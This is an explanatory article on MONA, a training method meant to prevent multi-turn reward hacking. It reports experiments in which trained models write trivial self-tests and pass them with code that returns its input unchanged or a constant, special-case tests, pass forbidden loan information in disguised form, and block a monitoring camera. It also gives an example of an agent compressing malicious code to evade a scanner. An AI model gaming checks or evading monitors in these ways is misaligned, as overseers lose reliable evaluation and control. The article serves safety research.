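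Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI companies should offer at least one widely accessible mode that optimises for users' long-term well-being rather than their approval of the next turn. Users would opt in and could choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks through a problem with them or challenges them. The assistant would have to justify any disagreement, and the user could overrule it. Training and evaluation would use outcomes such as less regret, better relationships and progress towards the user's goals.

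These outcomes are hard to turn into a reward. Psychologists have validated questionnaires for some of them, but the effects may take weeks to appear, and companies rarely learn what users did after a conversation. If a user answers one questionnaire after a month of daily conversations, that single noisy score reflects hundreds of replies and everything else that happened that month. Anderson and colleagues recognize this as a credit-assignment problem and warn that developers tend to fall back on frequent signals such as engagement, which a model can raise without helping the user.

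Better measurement would not settle which preferences should count. For example, a user who has become dependent on an assistant may sincerely report little regret. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight ways to define good behaviour when a system can change what people want, and finds that each either permits undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious. It also concludes that the choice of horizon, or how far ahead a system optimizes, can only partly reduce undesirable influence. MONA, a training method that uses approval but ignores the rewards of later turns, uses the shortest possible horizon.

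## Optimizing each turn alone to prevent multi-turn reward hacking

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind introduced MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). The method uses a short horizon as a safety measure, because some kinds of reward hacking increase reward only over several turns.

Reward hacking can happen in a single turn, as when a model flatters a user who then rates the reply highly. A multi-turn hack needs at least two actions, none of which would be enough on its own. For example, an agent might write very easy tests for its own code and then write bad code that passes them. Such hacks are harder to detect because each action can look harmless and an early action can make the evaluation of later ones less reliable. MONA is meant to prevent multi-turn hacks even when nobody can recognize them.

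### The objective

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to maximize the expected return $G_t$, which includes the rewards of later turns. With MONA, the agent learns to maximize only

$$r^I_t + r^A_t,$$

where $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward for the turn and $r^A_t$ is an overseer's approval. This is equivalent to setting $\gamma$ to 0 and adding the approval to the reward. In practice, the training code splits each attempt into single turns and updates the model on each turn's own reward.

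Wei and colleagues' search agent became much less accurate when they trained it on each turn separately, so a myopic agent may need foresight from another source, such as the overseer in MONA.

### Approval as a forecast

Non-myopic approval is an overseer's rating of how useful an action looks for the rest of the task, given without observing what the action led to. For example, an overseer can approve of a clarifying question because it will probably prevent a wrong booking, even if a guess would please the customer more at first.

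The overseer can be a person, a language model or a handwritten rule, and can take the agent's explanation into account. In a blog post about the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah write that an agent whose foresight comes from the reward learns plans that made sense to the overseer in advance, while an agent whose foresight comes from optimization learns whatever led to high rewards, including plans that nobody understands.

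Good forecasts can make a myopic agent better than the expert who provides them. Suppose the approval equals $V_\pi(s_{t+1})$, the return that an expert with policy $\pi$ would expect from the next state. With no discounting, the agent then maximizes

$$r_t + \mathbb{E}\big[V_\pi(s_{t+1})\big] = Q_\pi(s_t, a_t),$$

so it chooses the action with the highest value if the expert takes over afterwards. Suppose the expert is the earlier airline assistant, which succeeded 80% of the time when it asked for confirmation but only 60% overall. A model trained on accurate forecasts of these rates would always ask, and succeed at least 80% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, with perfect optimization, such an agent does at least as well as the expert from every state.

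### The incentive theorem

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that an agent trained with MONA can earn more only by changing the immediate result of its action and the rewards for the current turn, whereas with ordinary reinforcement learning it can earn more by changing any later state or reward.

The proof uses a diagram in which arrows lead from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to a reward that counts for the decision. In ordinary training, such chains run through every later state:

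$$a_t \rightarrow s_t \rightarrow s_{t+1} \rightarrow \cdots \rightarrow r_j.$$

Here $s_t$ is the state that follows the action. With MONA, the action still affects later states, but later rewards don't count for this decision, so the agent can't increase an action's reward by changing a later state. For example, writing easy tests still makes the next turn easier, but this adds nothing to the reward for the turn in which the agent writes them.

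The theorem assumes that the approval does not depend on later states. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action.

Removing the incentive for multi-turn reward hacking doesn't guarantee good behaviour. An agent could still start a multi-turn hack because the opening action happened to look good. It could also pursue a goal learned elsewhere in training by choosing actions that commit its later turns to that goal. A shorter horizon also doesn't always mean a lower return. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small problem in which an agent that optimizes one step ahead earns 91 and one that optimizes two steps ahead earns −91.

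### Easy tests in a coding task

The main experiment has two turns. In the first turn, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model reads a programming problem and writes ten tests. Another model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. In the second turn, the Gemini model writes code, and its reward is the share of its own tests that the code passes, minus a small penalty for length. The test score has a tenth of the weight of the code score.

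Suppose that a problem is hard, and that the model can write either thorough tests or easy ones, all of them correct. Ignoring the length penalty, the rewards might be:

| Tests | Reward for tests | Reward for code | Ordinary return from turn 1 | MONA reward at turn 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Easy | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours easy tests. MONA removes this advantage, but the test score does not reward thorough tests either. Whether the model writes them depends partly on how it behaved before training.

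Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times with identical rewards, so the methods differed only in whether the code reward also affected the test-writing turn. After about 500 steps, the model with ordinary training often repeated one trivial test ten times. When asked for a function that sorts a list, it tested only the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. This function was eight characters shorter than one that sorted the list, which reduced the length penalty by 0.016. Later in training, the model wrote functions that returned a constant.

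The model trained with MONA sorted the list. It earned a lower measured reward than the model with ordinary training but did better on high-quality tests that neither model had written. MONA had this advantage even though both models had tried the easy-test hack during training.

In this experiment, ordinary training produced the hack even though it included a turn-level reward for the tests. However, the researchers designed the task to make such a hack possible and easy to see. They also told the model that it was a bad programmer, because it otherwise solved these problems too well to improve much. The results show that MONA can prevent this kind of hack, but not how often one would arise in ordinary development.

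In another two-turn task, on loan applications, ordinary training taught the model to pass forbidden information to its later decision in disguised form, and MONA prevented this. An auction task gave no clear result because agents with ordinary training never settled on the expected collusion.

### Blocking the camera

Camera Dropbox is a four-by-four grid world that allows longer hacks. The agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole in a corner. It earns a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera at the other end of the row monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box falling in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, the episode continues and the agent can push both boxes into the hole.

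Suppose that the intended solution takes 6 steps and the hack takes 16. The designers' true preference is +1 for the first box and −1 for the second:

| Behaviour | Measured reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Push in one box | 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 | 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 |
| Block the camera and push in both | 2 − 0.16 = 1.84 | 0 − 0.16 = −0.16 |

Farquhar and colleagues created the approval by calculating the value of each state for an agent that solves the task as intended. They added random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer, and varied how many steps ahead the trained agent optimized.

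With exact approval, an agent that optimized only one step ahead learned the intended behaviour, while agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave strong performance without hacking. With no approval, agents also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but the one-step agent hacked less than it did with very noisy approval. The protection against hacking therefore came from the short horizon, and approval mainly helped agents perform the task well.

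The safe horizon depended on how many steps the hack took. In a version with four semi-transparent boxes, agents could look further ahead without hacking when blocking the camera took more boxes. Developers of a real system wouldn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to choose the horizon cautiously.

In another experiment, MONA training began with an agent that always hacked. The agent learned to behave as intended in about as many steps as one trained from scratch. This suggests that MONA changes which behavior training rewards, and doesn't only make the agent less likely to discover the hack.

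### When approval depends on outcomes

The protection can disappear if the overseer bases its approval on what happened after an action. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on the loan task by letting a frozen model finish each attempt and using its result as the approval for the first turn. The trained model learned to write its first turn to influence the frozen model's decision, and the multi-turn hack returned. In terms of the theorem, the approval had created a new chain of arrows from the first action, through a later state, to the reward used to train that action.

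Farquhar and colleagues arrange ways to produce approval from roughly the safest to the least safe:

| Source of the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the action would help if the overseer finished the task | Rules out plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | Limited to benefits that the overseer can foresee |
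| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | May foresee a successful hack and reward it |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulation | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulation | Close to ordinary training if the simulation is accurate |
| The overseer observes the real outcome | Can be identical to ordinary training |

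CollabLLM's reward, which comes from simulated continuations, is close to the fifth row. The hindsight feedback in *RLHS* also depends on simulated outcomes. Such feedback can expose single-turn hacks such as a false booking confirmation, but it also gives the agent an incentive to arrange later events that look good. Farquhar and colleagues argue that forecasts, combined with other remedies for single-turn hacks, would be safer for future superhuman systems.

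Some feedback from the environment may still be acceptable. In the discussion below the blog post, one of its authors recommends letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action. If the overseer wrongly approves a click on a restaurant's menu link, it can see the result and then approve going back and opening the booking page. The agent would be somewhat inefficient but still useful.

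### Learned approval in a 2026 reproduction

The exact approval in Camera Dropbox came from the true reward, which developers usually don't have. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced it with approval from two small classifiers. One predicts how likely a step is to be part of intended behaviour, and the other predicts how likely it is to be part of a hack. The approval is the difference between the two predictions.

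| Training | Hacked | Behaved as intended | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% | About 1 million |
| MONA, exact approval | 0% | 99.9% | About 1 million |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The first two rows come from results that DeepMind released, so they confirm the published contrast without repeating the PPO training. Heath did rerun the simpler version of the experiment, which uses no neural network.

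The third row is a new result, but it is weak evidence of safety because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. Its average true reward was −0.363, and an agent that does nothing useful for the full 50 steps gets −0.5, so most episodes probably ran out of time. Heath points out that longer training could make the agent more capable or cause the hacking to return. Most settings had only one run.

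The classifiers also have to learn what hacking looks like, but MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognize it. To avoid this problem, a learned approval model would have to predict usefulness from the overseer's own judgments.

### Why a turn reward is not enough

Most turn-level methods don't provide MONA's protection, because they let later results change the update for earlier turns. This can happen in several ways:

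| Method | What affects the update for an earlier turn |
|---|---|
| GTPO | The discounted rewards of later turns |
| Turn-PPO | Returns, including a critic's predictions of them |
| ProCredit | The final outcome |
| HCAPO and GraphHCA | The action's relation to the final outcome |
| mtGRPO | Only the turn's own reward |
| MONA | The turn's own reward and a forecast |

GTPO, from *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025), gives each turn its own rule-based reward and then credits the turn with the sum of rewards from that point onward. If easy tests written in one turn raise the reward for code written in a later turn, the earlier turn gets credit too. A critic has the same effect because its predictions carry later rewards back to earlier tokens, as *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* explains. Hindsight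 credit goes further by using the outcome directly to decide which actions helped.

Potential-based shaping doesn't help either. As *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) notes, it preserves the actions that are best for the final outcome, so if a hack scores highest on the measured outcome, shaping preserves the hack.

The mtGRPO method in *MTDrive* (2026), which trains models for autonomous driving, resembles MONA in that it gives each turn only its own reward, which it compares with the rewards for the same turn in other attempts. But its purpose is to keep a bad first turn from getting credit for a good second one, and unlike MONA, it has no overseer to forecast an action's later value. This separation would fail if a turn's score already reflected the outcome, which can happen when a judge reads the whole attempt before scoring each turn.

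Developers often have a reason to give earlier turns more credit for the final outcome. When *ProCredit* raised the discount factor from 0.95 to 1, the share of tasks completed rose by about 3, 10 and 13 points for models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. Weakening the link to the outcome may therefore reduce task completion, although this result doesn't measure how much MONA, which replaces later rewards with a forecast, would reduce it.

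### Limits and present use

MONA doesn't prevent single-turn hacks, such as sycophancy when the overseer prefers a flattering reply. In the coding task, the agent sometimes wrote code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer, which takes only one turn. The length penalty outweighed the reward for doing this. Developers can also make each turn smaller, so that the overseer can evaluate it accurately and it can do less damage. For a very capable agent, a safe turn might have to be very short.

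The method also discourages good plans that the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a mistake to leading players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have rated it poorly, so MONA would have discouraged it. In Go, this would hurt performance with no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. MONA makes more sense when the reward is unreliable and a plan the overseer can't understand may be a hack.

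DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also acknowledges the loss in performance and adds that a very powerful agent could still exploit the approval.

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues considered the risks from existing systems limited, so they advised developers to improve monitoring first and did not recommend MONA. They made an exception where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable, because ordinary training against a monitor can teach an agent to evade it. For example, an agent trained to make money might send malicious code and learn to compress it so that a scanner misses it. With MONA, compressing the code would earn no extra reward unless the overseer thought it looked useful.

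*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent frontier models hack their rewards in more varied and sophisticated ways, and that this has caused some real-world incidents. It proposes confining what a model learns from detected hacks to a set of parameters that developers remove after training. In experiments with small models, this also prevented some hacks that the monitor had missed. The method needs a monitor that detects at least some of the hacking, which MONA does not, but it lets developers keep using rewards from later turns.
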